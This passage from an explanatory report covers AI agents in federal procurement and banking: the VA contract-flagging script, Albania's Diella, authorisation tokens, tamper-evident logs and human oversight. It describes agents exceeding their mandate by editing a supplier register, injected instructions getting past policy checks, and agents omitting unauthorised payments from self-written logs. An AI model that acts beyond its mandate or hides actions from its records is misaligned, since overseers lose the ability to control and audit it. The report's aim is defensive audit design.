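Firm A wins by 0.2 points. If a human evaluator had given it 81 for quality, one point less than the model did, its total would have been 76.6 and Firm B would have won. A contracting officer has the legal authority to sign the award even if nobody has read the bids, but the result then depends on one point in the model's score. A losing bidder may be able to challenge such an award through a bid protest.

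When agencies assess whether a contractor's work has become an inherently governmental function, the Federal Acquisition Regulation requires them to consider how far it restricts officials' discretion and decision-making responsibility. The same test works for AI. Officers can treat an AI ranking as advice if they have the bids, the time to read them and the freedom to disagree. They may have no real discretion if the ranking arrives at 4 p.m. and they must announce the award at 5 p.m.

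The FAR also lets an agency delegate some routine buying to a contractor, who may acquire supplies at prices within a specified range, subject to other reasonable conditions. Letting an AI agent reorder printer paper within a set price range would be similar, though an official would still need to hold the authority under which it places each order.

### What M-25-21 asks of agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets government-wide policy on how US agencies use AI. On 3 April 2025, its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which applies extra safeguards to high-impact AI. The memorandum defines this as AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to government services, or health and safety.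 A system can be high-impact even when a person is involved.

The memorandum lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including decisions about benefits and federal employment, but the list does not include procurement. A purchasing tool can still qualify under the general definition if the agency itself recognises that the tool is high-impact. A tool that ranks office-furniture suppliers would probably not qualify, but one that selects which hospital maintenance contracts to end could, because patients may be hurt if the work stops.

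For a high-impact use, Vought requires an agency to:

- test the system before deployment, under conditions that reflect its expected use;
- complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the development team reviews and an official who accepts the risk signs;
- monitor the system for problems, including those caused by later changes;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
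- give affected individuals a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback.

Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and must stop using any high-impact system that does not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary where the law allows. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them. The memorandum does not cover AI in national security systems. It also creates no rights for the public, so a losing bidder could not sue merely because an agency skipped the impact assessment.

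One official signs the impact assessment, accepting the risk of using the tool, and a different official, the contracting officer, signs the award, committing the government to a purchase. If the tool is later found to have misread bids, an auditor may need to question both.

PolicyRisk, a secondary website, listed M-25-21 as in force in May 2026. That is weak evidence of its status in December, so an agency or auditor should confirm it with OMB. Compliance is a separate matter. FedScoop reports that the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) found that the department had given clinical staff generative AI chat tools without proper oversight. The review ran from October 2025 to February 2026, before the one-year deadline in April 2026, and it concerned patient care rather than purchasing agents. Public audit evidence about purchasing agents remains thin.

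### The script that marked veterans' contracts for cancellation

The best-documented case of AI in federal contracting involves cancelling contracts. It began at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in March 2025, after a presidential order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, joined the VA review on 17 March for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting body. By his second day he had written a script that used OpenAI models to label contracts "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel them. ProPublica obtained the code and the list of flagged contracts, and published its findings that June.

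The script gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or about 2,500 words. The model extracted details such as the contract's value in one pass and judged whether the VA needed the contract in a second. The instructions told it to spare work that directly supported patient care and to flag services that VA staff could easily do themselves. ProPublica's analysis of the prompts shows that they did not explain which support services a hospital depends on or which contracts the law required. The model was also supposed to judge whether prices were reasonable, without any information about normal prices.

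Some of the errors were easy to check. The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000 and public databases held the correct figures. It flagged internet service for VA offices because the service was several steps removed from clinical care. It also flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. In that case, it had found none of the details it was asked to extract and flagged the contract on the assumption that the work was administrative.

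Lavingia blamed a lack of time and the older models available at the VA, and said that staff later corrected the contract values. He also said he would never recommend simply doing what his code suggested. But the instructions had a bias that human review would have needed to correct. ProPublica found that clarifications added after earlier errors dealt only with cases where the model had flagged too few contracts.

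The script flagged more than 2,000 contracts. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. That is about 1% of the list, but the true share could be higher because the VA had not published a reliable account of its cancellations. The script also may not have caused these cancellations, since officials could have chosen the same contracts for other reasons.

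Many of the cuts came too early for the script to have caused them. Richard Blumenthal and Angus King of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025) noted in a letter to the VA's inspector general that the department had announced 585 cancellations on 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia arrived. Committee staff analysed more than 650 contracts terminated between 20 January and 30 May. The department had reversed some of its earlier cancellations after a list leaked.

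It is less clear who made the decisions. Lavingia said he gave the list to VA employees and that no contract ended without human review. The department told ProPublica that career experts, senior leaders and contracting officials examined each decision. But many VA employees said they could not tell who had made the final choice. Before Lavingia's analysis, an internal email had limited staff to 255 characters to justify keeping a contract, and one employee recalled having only a few hours to respond. These accounts show that the wider review was rushed, but they do not show how officials handled the AI list.

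Every contract the VA terminated should have a signed termination notice. GAO explains in *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) that a contracting officer must notify the contractor in writing when the government ends a contract for convenience, which means the contractor is not at fault. The notice would show who used the authority to end the contract, but not whether that person had read the contract or relied on the model's label, so an auditor would also need the reasons in the contract file.

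Those reasons would settle whether the tool only gave advice. If officers reviewed each contract afresh, they used the list only to find contracts to examine. If they cancelled contracts because the model had labelled them "munchable", the label was in effect the decision. The same fact would determine whether a similar tool was high-impact under M-25-21, which OMB issued about two weeks after Lavingia wrote the first version.

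A published list of terminated contracts is also poor evidence that anyone exercised the authority to terminate them. GAO compared DOGE's public list of 13,476 supposedly terminated contracts with federal procurement data and found that many had not been terminated. The list claimed $1.7 billion in savings from a Defense Health Agency contract on which officials had taken no action. GAO's detailed sample did not include the VA, but *Facing painful cuts, the VA reported dubious savings to DOGE* (Fahrenthold, Nehamas and Singer-Vine) found that the VA had also claimed credit for cancelling contracts it had not cancelled.

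### Diella, the minister without an office

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet and oversee public procurement. He promised that this would make tenders free of corruption. Diella was already a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's online services portal.

The title of minister gave Diella no legal authority. When the president approved the new cabinet on 15 September, Diella was not among its 16 members, according to DW. The decree instead made Rama responsible for establishing and running the "virtual minister", which had no legal existence of its own. DW cites Article 2 of the decree for this, while Tirana Times (2025) cites Article 3. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that the avatar's speech to parliament that month defended its position on the ground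 that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". Even if that argument were right, the system would still have needed an appointment, which the decree did not give it.

Diella's planned work was also more modest than its title suggests. McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, describes a system that would help to draft terms of reference, set eligibility criteria and price limits, and check that bidders' documents were complete. A human procurement expert would review its recommendations at each stage before they became official. On that description, Diella would give advice, and the officials who accept its recommendations would keep the authority.

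The advice could still decide who wins. If Diella proposed requiring bidders to have completed three contracts worth €10 million each, and the expert accepted this without asking why, most small firms would be excluded before anyone scored a bid. The planned audit trail would help only if it recorded the expert's reasons as well as Diella's proposal.

The government's promises are much better documented than what Diella has done in real tenders. SamSearch's *Albania Unveils AI-Driven Procurement System to Enhance Public Transparency* describes a planned platform that would cover everything from market research to contract monitoring, with procurement fully digital before 2030. Brojka (2026), in *AI in public Procurement*, argues that governments need a legal and policy framework for deploying AI responsibly. In Albania, such a framework would have to identify the official who can reject Diella's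 recommendations and the one who signs the contract.

Diella's best-documented legal dispute so far is about an actor's likeness, not a tender. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that Anila Bisha, whose face and voice the avatar uses, says she never consented to that use. She is suing the Albanian government.

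## Recording what the agent did

A signed termination notice or payment approval shows that someone used their authority, but not what an AI system did beforehand. For that, a reviewer needs the action record. Someone who was not there should be able to establish from it:

- which mandate the agent acted under, and who answers for that mandate;
- what data the agent used, as the data stood at the time;
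- which versions of the model, its instructions and its tools were running;
- which checks and approvals the action went through, and whether it passed them;
- what happened as a result.

*Auditable Agents* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, also covers whether a reviewer can trust the record. Under this framework, an auditor cannot decide whether an agent complied with a policy if the record lacks even one field that the policy depends on.

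ProPublica had to obtain the script's code to learn how little of each document the model had read when it reviewed veterans' contracts. A record of the data the model used would have shown this for every contract on the list.

### Why logs, transcripts and explanations fall short

Most computer systems already keep a log. According to *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026), traditional logs often record the user, the system and the time, but omit the agent's registered purpose, the accountable owner, the approval of the mandate, the rules that failed and whether the service arrived. In the invoice fraud, such a log would probably list the payment and the edit to the register, but not the mandate that forbade the edit.

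A chat transcript contains what the user asked for and what the agent replied, which may differ from what the agent did. It is also weak evidence of approval. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. Its agent sends a document to a press address after the user confirms in the chat window, but the confirmation shows only that someone using that account clicked a button in the agent's own interface. The firm's policy requires an approval, held on a separate authorisation server, that names the recipient and the exact file. The server has no such approval, so the email violates the policy.

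The model's account of its reasons is a poor substitute for a record of what it did, though it is the most tempting one because it reads like an answer to the examiner's question. A model can give a sensible reason for either of two opposite decisions. When Han ran the same credit case repeatedly on a hosted model, one run changed a clear approval to a referral and cited a single late payment as the reason. A loan officer could have defended either result, so the quality of the explanation would not help a reviewer work out what produced the decision.

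*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves the model's reasoning out of the record because reasoning text varies between providers and versions, may contain private or proprietary material, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. It stores the model's proposed action instead. Gong and colleagues keep the stated reasons but don't use them to decide whether an action was authorised. Their approach seems better where the contract permits it, since an explanation such as "the supplier emailed new bank details" would lead an investigator to the forged email.

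### Separating the proposal from the permission

Gong and colleagues' design prevents an agent from giving itself permission, and it produces most of the action record along the way. A payment goes through six steps:

1. The agent fills in a structured proposal, which they call a financial action intent. It has fixed fields for the amount, recipient, payment route and so on. The agent cannot pay anyone directly.
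2. A separate program, with no AI model in it, compares the proposal with the mandate, the current policy, the limits and any approval the policy requires. The same inputs always produce the same decision.
3. If the proposal passes, the program issues a token, which is a signed permission for that one action. The token carries a fingerprint of the exact proposal, an expiry time and a nonce (a number that the payment system will accept only once). If the proposal fails, the program refuses it and records a reason code. It also refuses, or refers the case to a person, when it cannot verify something material.
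4. The payment system checks the token for itself.
5. It makes the payment and marks the nonce as used in a single operation, so that nobody can use the token again.
6. The case stays open until the institution has confirmed delivery and matched the payment to its accounts.

The condition in the fourth step is

Execute(I, t) = 1 if and only if Verify(τ) = 1, Bind(τ, h(I)) = 1, t < t_exp and n is unused

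where I is the proposal, t the time, τ the token, h(I) the proposal's fingerprint, t_exp the expiry time and n the nonce. If someone changes the account number after the check, h(I) changes too and the payment system rejects the token.

The checkpoint that Guda and colleagues proposed verifies that an agent's role allows it to use the payment tool, while this design verifies that the agent may make the particular payment. Either could have stopped the invoice fraud, but only if it also covered edits to the supplier register. A bank that checked only payments would have compared the fraudster's account with a register the agent had already changed, and found a match.

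Gong and colleagues tested the design on 48 scripted cases, twelve each in treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Each set had two valid actions, nine attacks and one payment for a service that never arrived. They ran every case through three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded (of 36) | Valid actions accepted (of 8) | Undelivered services marked complete (of 4) | Required evidence kept |
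|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acts directly | 36 | 8 | 4 | 38.5% |
| The agent's own workflow checks the policy first | 20 | 8 | 4 | 53.8% |
| A separate program decides and the payment system checks its token | 0 | 8 | 0 | 100% |

The middle arrangement caught excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates and missing approvals. It missed outdated policies, injected instructions, reuse of a single permission, and changes to the recipient or payment route after the check.

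The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because Gong and colleagues wrote the attacks, the defences and the weaker arrangements, and no live AI model took part. They also did not test stolen keys or a compromised control program. The experiment shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often a bank's version would fail.

### One complete record

Suppose a US bank uses this design to pay a cleaning contractor $48,000. The record below is invented, but its fields follow the groups that Gong and colleagues list.

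| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | AP-07, registered to pay approved supplier invoices |
| Mandate | M-112, version 3: up to $50,000 an invoice and $400,000 a day, to accounts on the supplier register; no edits to the register; expires 31 December 2026 |
| Accountable person | Dana Ruiz, head of accounts payable; the payments committee approved the mandate on 6 July 2026 |
| Proposed action | Pay $48,000.00 to Hartwell Cleaning, account ending 4471, by bank transfer, for invoice 2291 |
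| Data used | Invoice 2291, purchase order 880 and Hartwell's register entry as of 10:14 on 12 November, with a fingerprint of each stored copy |
| Register history | The supplier-records team last changed the account number on 3 May 2024 |
| Model and tools | Hosted model, release of 1 September 2026; instructions, version 12; register tool, version 5 |
| Model's stated reason | "Invoice matches order and confirmed delivery" (for diagnosis only) |
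| Human approval | Lee Osei, payments manager, at 10:31; covers proposal 7c1e, including the account number |
| Rules, policy version 14 | Mandate in force: pass. Invoice limit: pass. Day's total of $259,300: pass. Account matches register: pass. Account unchanged for 30 days: pass. Approver did not prepare the payment: pass |
| Decision | Allowed at 10:32:04; reason code A-00, all rules passed |
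| Token | For proposal 7c1e; nonce 83f0; valid until 10:37; used at 10:32:07 |
| Result | Transfer 90817 settled on 13 November |
| Delivery and accounts | The facilities team confirmed October's cleaning on 2 November; finance matched the payment to the bank statement on 16 November |
| Integrity | Previous entry's fingerprint 5be2; this entry's fingerprint c09d; control program's signature |

The settlement and the match to the bank statement came after the decision, so the bank adds them as new, linked entries without changing the original. The table shows the linked entries together and shortens the fingerprints, which in practice are 64 characters long.

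A reviewer might start with the fingerprint 7c1e. It appears in both the approval and the token, which means Osei approved the same amount, payee and account that the control program allowed. The reviewer can confirm this by recalculating the fingerprint from the proposed action. The reviewer should then compare the mandate with the signed original, not just with the summary in the record. Finally, the bank statement confirms where the money went. This is the most valuable check because neither the agent nor the control program wrote the statement.

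If this had been the fraud, the register history would show that AP-07 had changed the account number that same morning. The payment would have failed the 30-day rule, and the control program would have refused it. If the bank had never thought of a 30-day rule, the payment would have passed every other rule and the money would have been sent. Even then, the reviewer could find the cause in the register history and see from the mandate that AP-07 had no authority to make the change. The record would still not show whether Osei had looked at the account number before approving it.

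### How a log reveals tampering

A reviewer also needs to know that nobody has altered the record since it was made. The usual method relies on a hash, the fingerprint in the example, which a computer calculates from a file's contents. Changing one character produces a different hash, and for a modern method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. In a hash chain, the calculation for each entry also includes the previous entry's hash.

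A simplified example shows why this helps. Each fingerprint is the remainder after adding the payment to seven times the previous fingerprint and dividing by 97. The first entry has no previous fingerprint, so it uses zero. Someone later changes the second payment from $48,000 to $4,800.

| Entry | Original payment | Original fingerprint | Recalculated after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,200 | 36 | 36 |
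| 2 | $48,000 | 43 | 8 |
| 3 | $700 | 31 | 77 |

An auditor who repeats the sums gets 8 for the second entry, but the log still has 43. If the forger replaces the 43 with an 8, the third entry no longer matches. The verification tool in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorises agents from outside the machines they run on, works through a log this way and reports the first mismatch.

A forger could recalculate every later entry, but signatures make that harder. The control program signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed exactly that content. An administrator who controls both the log and the key could still rewrite everything. Giving the latest fingerprint to someone else at regular intervals makes such a rewrite detectable. If the bank's external auditor already holds the number 31 and the rewritten log ends in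 77, the auditor can tell that the log was changed.

Bindschaedler and colleagues altered a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits. It missed the edit to the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against. Fingerprints of whole batches exposed that edit too. Detecting two conflicting versions of the same log required copies held outside the system, and the researchers used a public blockchain for these. A bank may not need a blockchain, since they accept that storage nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audit.

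*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses a different structure, the Merkle tree. The system combines the hashes of entries in pairs and repeats the process on the results until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of 10,000, the institution supplies that entry and 14 hashes, which total 448 bytes. A bank could therefore prove to an examiner that one payment is in the log without disclosing the other 9,999 entries.

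In Zhang's system, a small trusted program called PunkGo is the only one that can write to the log. To test it, Zhang recorded five actions, then bypassed the program and altered the third entry in the database. The entry's hash no longer matched the tree, and the proof failed. On a desktop computer, recording an action took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds, and the system handled about 400 actions a second. Producing a proof from 10,000 entries took about 19 milliseconds. A test with 100,000 entries was impractical because the program reloads every earlier hash each time it adds an entry. Zhang designed PunkGo for personal computers and thinks this problem can be fixed, but a large bank could not use the system as it stands.

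PunkGo also keeps no record of actions it refuses for exceeding an agent's permissions. That would be a serious gap in a bank, where repeated refused attempts to edit the supplier register may be the first sign of an attack.

### What an intact log cannot show

A hash can reveal changes made to an entry after it is written, but an entry that was false from the start will still pass verification. With PunkGo, the agent carries out the action itself and reports what it did, and PunkGo checks the format of the report. If the agent reports a payment to account 4471 when the money went elsewhere, the log preserves the error.

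*Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the service receiving a request should sign the receipt, because otherwise the software that misbehaves also writes the record. For a payment, that means taking the result from the payment system instead of the agent. Even a reliable receipt records only part of a transaction. Gong and colleagues examined 1,193 payments on a public blockchain and found that anyone could confirm the paying and receiving addresses, the amount and the nonce, but nothing on the blockchain established who had given the mandate or whether the buyer had received the service.

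Omissions are harder to detect than false entries. Zhao proves that no rule can detect them from the agent's log alone. Suppose an agent makes two authorised payments and logs both. In another possible history, it makes the same two payments and a third, unauthorised one, which it leaves out of the log. The two logs are identical, including their signatures and hashes. A reviewer who reads only the log cannot tell which history occurred, and so cannot safely conclude that every payment was authorised.

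Reviewers today mostly have to rely on a record written only by the software that runs the agent. *Hearsay* (2026), a benchmark of agent records, found this in all sixteen agent frameworks it covers. Human and AI readers could often name what had gone wrong in a run, but the best of them noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made to the records. Zhao cites another result from the same research, in which a hash chain over the software's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

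The reviewer should compare the agent's action records with an independently written record, such as a bank statement, and look for entries missing from either one. If the bank statement shows 212 payments and the action records cover 211, one payment needs explaining. If the action records include a payment that is missing from the statement, the agent may have reported something that never happened. Zhao notes that one well-documented exception disproves a claim such as "a person approves every payment", whereas supporting the claim requires evidence covering every payment.

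Bank payments are easier to check than many other actions because another institution also records them. The supplier register needs its own log of edits, which the agent cannot write to. In procurement, the portal that receives bids can provide a second record. If the portal received 80 bids and the evaluators scored 20, the agency should be able to produce a rejection record for each of the other 60.

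### Running the decision again

A bank can often reconstruct a decision from stored evidence without running anything. Replay means rerunning part of the process and comparing the result with the record. The control program and the AI model behave very differently when replayed.

The control program applies fixed rules, so replay can be exact. Given the same proposal, the same register entry and policy version 14, the program should allow the $48,000 payment again in five years, provided the bank has kept the old policy and software that can run it. In Gong and colleagues' test, an independent check could replay all 48 decisions made under their design and none of those made under the other two arrangements. A successful replay shows that the decision followed the policy, but the policy may still have been a poor one.

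A hosted model may give different answers to the same question, even when developers set its "temperature" to zero so that it always picks the most likely next word. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) attributes most of this variation to batching, citing work by the company Thinking Machines Lab. A provider processes many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. A tiny difference in rounding can change one word, after which the rest of the answer may diverge. Providers can prevent this, but the service then runs more slowly.

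Han measured how often models changed their decisions when run repeatedly on 32 invented financial cases. A small model on a local computer, with its temperature at zero, gave its usual decision in all 320 runs. A hosted model with the same setting and a fixed release date departed from its usual decision once in 320 runs. A newer hosted model, which no longer accepted a temperature setting, did so once in 960 runs. Two departures are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that a bank cannot count on exact repetition.

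New releases caused more trouble. Han put the same cases to four releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release gave the same decisions as the first, but agreement then fell to 29 of 32. Every changed decision was more cautious, such as "hold" instead of "buy", and the third and fourth releases changed the decisions on different cases. The newer decisions may well have been better, but they could not show what the bank had originally decided.

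*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites more encouraging evidence. In one experiment, more than 98% of the words and word fragments were identical under fixed settings, and another achieved exact repetition on fixed hardware. Both results depend on keeping the same model and settings, which a bank can do with a model it runs itself. Even a 98% match could be inadequate, because the words that differ could include the decision itself, such as "approve".

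An agent can also reach the same decision through different steps when it is run again. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a different sequence of lookups could be harmless or could mean that the agent consulted different information. When Han ran ten agents in sequence, the recorded steps varied between repetitions in all 32 cases, but the final decision varied in only 25. A bank that reports a successful replay should therefore say what it reran and what it compared.

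The practical course is to store the model's output when the model produces it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats the stored output as a fixed input, reruns the predictable software around it, and reports how often a fresh run of the model matches the stored output. For a refused loan, the bank would then rely on the stored output and use a fresh run only to help diagnose a fault.

### How much to keep

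Tamper-evident logging needs little storage and adds little delay. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 512 bytes per action on artificial workloads, compared with 272 for a plain log, and a delay of about 48 millionths of a second. A million actions a day would produce roughly 187 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a laptop. The invoices, emails and bids behind those actions take up far more space and create more serious difficulties.

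A full record of a loan decision contains the applicant's income and debts, and a full record of a tender contains rival firms' prices. One way to limit the exposure of this information is to keep only cryptographic fingerprints of the documents in the log and store the documents separately, encrypted. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, each action has its own key, so an auditor investigating three actions out of a thousand can receive just three keys. But anyone who compels the bank to hand over the key for a whole batch can read everything in that batch.

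The same separation lets an institution erase personal data without breaking the chain. *aiAuthZ* clears old documents while keeping their fingerprints and the outcome of each decision. Afterwards the bank can prove that it refused a loan on a certain date, but can no longer show what information it relied on. Erasing the documents while the customer can still challenge the refusal would be unwise. Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that this kind of erasure may not always satisfy EU data protection law.

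Banks argue that the amount of detail should depend on the risk. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, asks for traceability "proportionate to the risks" as each firm assesses them. But the bank accepts that firms should be able to reconstruct who authorised material actions, within what scope, and how that authority changed as work passed between agents. It adds that firms using outside products may depend on their suppliers for the necessary information.

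JPMorgan Chase would bear the cost of stricter rules, but its argument is reasonable. An assistant that summarises internal memos does not need the fifteen fields in the example. But a firm assesses the risk beforehand, and if its assessment turns out to be wrong, it cannot create the missing record afterwards. The EU's future logging duties for high-risk AI will not settle what firms should record. Zhao observes that the law requires automatic logs without specifying which records would prove a particular claim.

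A sensible compromise would be to keep a short record of every action that changes another system, listing the mandate, the action, the decision and the result. The record would also include the full inputs when an agent moves money, refuses a customer or rejects a bid. Changes to a supplier's bank details should be recorded with full inputs too, even though no money moves at the time.

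## When human approval counts as oversight

The example record from a US bank shows that Lee Osei, the payments manager, approved the payment to Hartwell Cleaning, but not whether Osei checked the account number first. Design Pty, a company that responded to an international consultation on AI in finance, complained about this gap in the proposed guidance, which relied on human approval without addressing how a firm creates, documents and later verifies it.

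The Financial Stability Board (FSB) had issued that guidance as a draft in June 2026. Under the draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, oversight is meaningful when people have "sufficient ability, authority, and incentive to intervene". Osei's approval is evidence of authority, but weak evidence of ability or incentive.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

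A person can approve each action before it happens, watch the agent run and stop it if necessary, or review a sample of its actions afterwards. Each of these would have affected the invoice fraud differently.

| Form of oversight | What it could have done about the fraud | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Stopped the payment, if the approver saw that the account had changed | Takes a person's time for every action |
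| Supervision with power to stop | Halted the agent after an alert about the edit to the register | Cannot undo what the agent has already done |
| Review of samples | Found the edit, if the sample included it | The money has probably gone |

Effective supervision depends on how quickly a person can stop the agent. An agent that makes 6,000 payments in an eight-hour day makes 12.5 a minute, so if a supervisor takes four minutes to notice an alert, understand it and press stop, the agent will have made another 50 payments. The FSB's draft calls the stopping mechanism a kill switch and includes gentler versions, in which the system hands work back to people in stages. These matter because a supervisor who can only shut the system down completely may hesitate to do so on payday.

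Sampling is better at finding recurring faults than single frauds. If ten payments are bad and reviewers check a random 5% of all payments, they have about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of seeing at least one bad payment. If the same fault affects 200 payments, they are almost certain to find it.

The FSB's draft also describes using AI to monitor other AI and alert people to problems, which may become necessary as the number of agents grows. MSP Advisory, another respondent, warned that automated checkers could fail together with the systems they oversee, and wanted the guidance to require checkers that fail independently.

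The suitable form of oversight depends largely on whether anyone can undo the action. Sampling is probably enough for summaries of internal memos. A large payment to a new account needs approval, since the bank may never get the money back. Rejecting a bid falls between the two, because an agency can restore a wrongly rejected bid at little expense before it awards the contract but only at great expense afterwards. An agency could therefore let an agent sort the bids, as long as a person reviews the rejections before the award.

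### What an approver needs

Approvers need to see the facts that could show an action is wrong, preferably from a source other than the agent. The manager in the invoice fraud saw a sum and a name. A line on the screen reading "account number changed today by the payments agent" would have given the manager a reason to refuse. But an agent that has accepted a forged email may describe the new account as routine if it writes the approver's summary. The approval screen should therefore take such warnings directly from the register's log.

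The approver also has to be able to recognise a bad proposal. In its draft, the FSB asks firms to make sure that staff can assess a system's outputs and understand its limits. AI Standards Lab told the FSB that firms may run short of senior people who can oversee AI if it takes over the repetitive analytical work through which junior staff learn. Someone who has never matched an invoice by hand may not know which discrepancies are suspicious.

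An approver's targets must not undermine their authority to refuse. A clerk whose bonus depends on clearing the queue by five o'clock may have the formal authority to refuse payments but stands to lose money by using it. The FSB's draft suggests performance measures that reward the quality of oversight decisions. A bank could also let an approver hold a payment without first proving that something is wrong with it.

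Finally, the institution needs a record of refusals. The draft advises investigating people who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them, and JPMorgan Chase recommends reviewing patterns of approval, modification, escalation and override. A clerk who refuses nothing for a month may be careless, or the agent may have made no mistakes. The institution can find out by planting false proposals in the queue, much as airports test their X-ray screeners with images of fake weapons. If it plants 20 and the clerk refuses six, the best estimate is that approval stops 30% of bad proposals of that kind. With so few tests, the true rate could easily be 15% or 50%, but even this rough estimate is more useful than a count of approvals.

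### Why volume defeats approval

The approver's remaining need is time, and the amount is simple to calculate. If agents take 6,000 actions a day and each deserves three minutes of review, the bank needs

6,000 × 3 ÷ 60 = 300 hours of review a day

Suppose a bank's AI takes 6,000 actions a day and each needs three minutes of review. If each reviewer spends six hours a day reviewing, the bank needs 50 reviewers. With only five, it has 30 hours of review time, or 18 seconds for each action, but it can still report that a person approves everything.

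A risk-based trigger sends only some actions to a person. Suppose the bank refers any payment above £10,000 and any payment to a payee who is new or whose details changed in the past 30 days. If these rules select 240 of the 6,000 payments, reviewing each for three minutes would take 12 hours. The reviewers have 30 hours, so they can spend seven and a half minutes on each payment, which is long enough to ring the payee on a number the bank already had.

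The comparison below assumes that 30 of the day's payments are bad and that the trigger picks out 24 of them. The detection rates are also assumptions.

| | Review everything | Review triggered payments |
|---|---|---|
| Payments reviewed | 6,000 | 240 |
| Time for each | 18 seconds | 7.5 minutes |
| Bad payments that reach a reviewer | 30 | 24 |
| Share of those that the reviewer stops | 30% | 85% |
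| Bad payments stopped | 9 | About 20 |

Six bad payments now go out without anyone looking at them, which may be uncomfortable to explain to an examiner, but the bank still stops more than twice as many as it would under universal approval. On these assumptions, the trigger stops more bad payments than universal approval as long as it flags at least 11 of the 30.

If human approval is required only above a set value, a fraudster could divide £48,000 into five payments of £9,600, so the limit should also apply to the total each payee receives. JPMorgan Chase proposes considering an action's consequences, whether it can be reversed, its sensitivity and its effect outside the firm. The FSB's draft mentions a low confidence score from the AI as another possible reason to involve a person. That is a weak defence against fraud, because an agent that has accepted a forged email as real may give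 a high score.

Reviewers should also check a random sample of the payments that the trigger let through, or the bank won't learn what the trigger misses. A 2% sample of those 5,760 payments would take about six hours a day to check.

### How readily people accept automated advice

Even with enough time, an approver may miss a bad proposal because nearly all the others are good. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for target objects in images resembling X-rayed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Approving payments is a different task, but it presents a similar difficulty, which gets worse as the agent improves and bad proposals become rarer.

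The closest evidence from finance is an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). In it, 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system they were free to disagree with. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

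Evidence from experiments in public administration is more mixed. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) told participants in the Netherlands that a prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert, and gave them other information that cast doubt on it. In three studies, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, they found no evidence that people followed the algorithm more than the expert. The participants in the largest study were civil servants, who may have been warier than usual because an algorithm had recently helped officials wrongly accuse families of benefits fraud, causing a national scandal. The result also does not rule out that people trust both sources too much.

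*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in using AI. One group received correct recommendations from a language model, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The doctors who received errors scored about 73% for diagnostic accuracy and the others about 85%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. This gap overstates how far the errors misled the doctors, because some of it reflects the loss of the good advice that the comparison group had in every case.

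Adding a person can still help. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. But combinations tended to improve results on tasks where people alone did better than the AI. A bank therefore has reason to send people the cases in which they can find out something the agent could not, for instance by phoning a supplier, because a clerk who reads the same forged email as the agent adds much less.

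These experiments mostly tested advice on a decision that the person still had to make. An agent's proposal, by contrast, is finished work, and the easiest response is to click "approve". The effect sizes may differ for proposals, but there is little reason to expect people to be more critical of them than they are of advice.

### What the FSB changed between June and October

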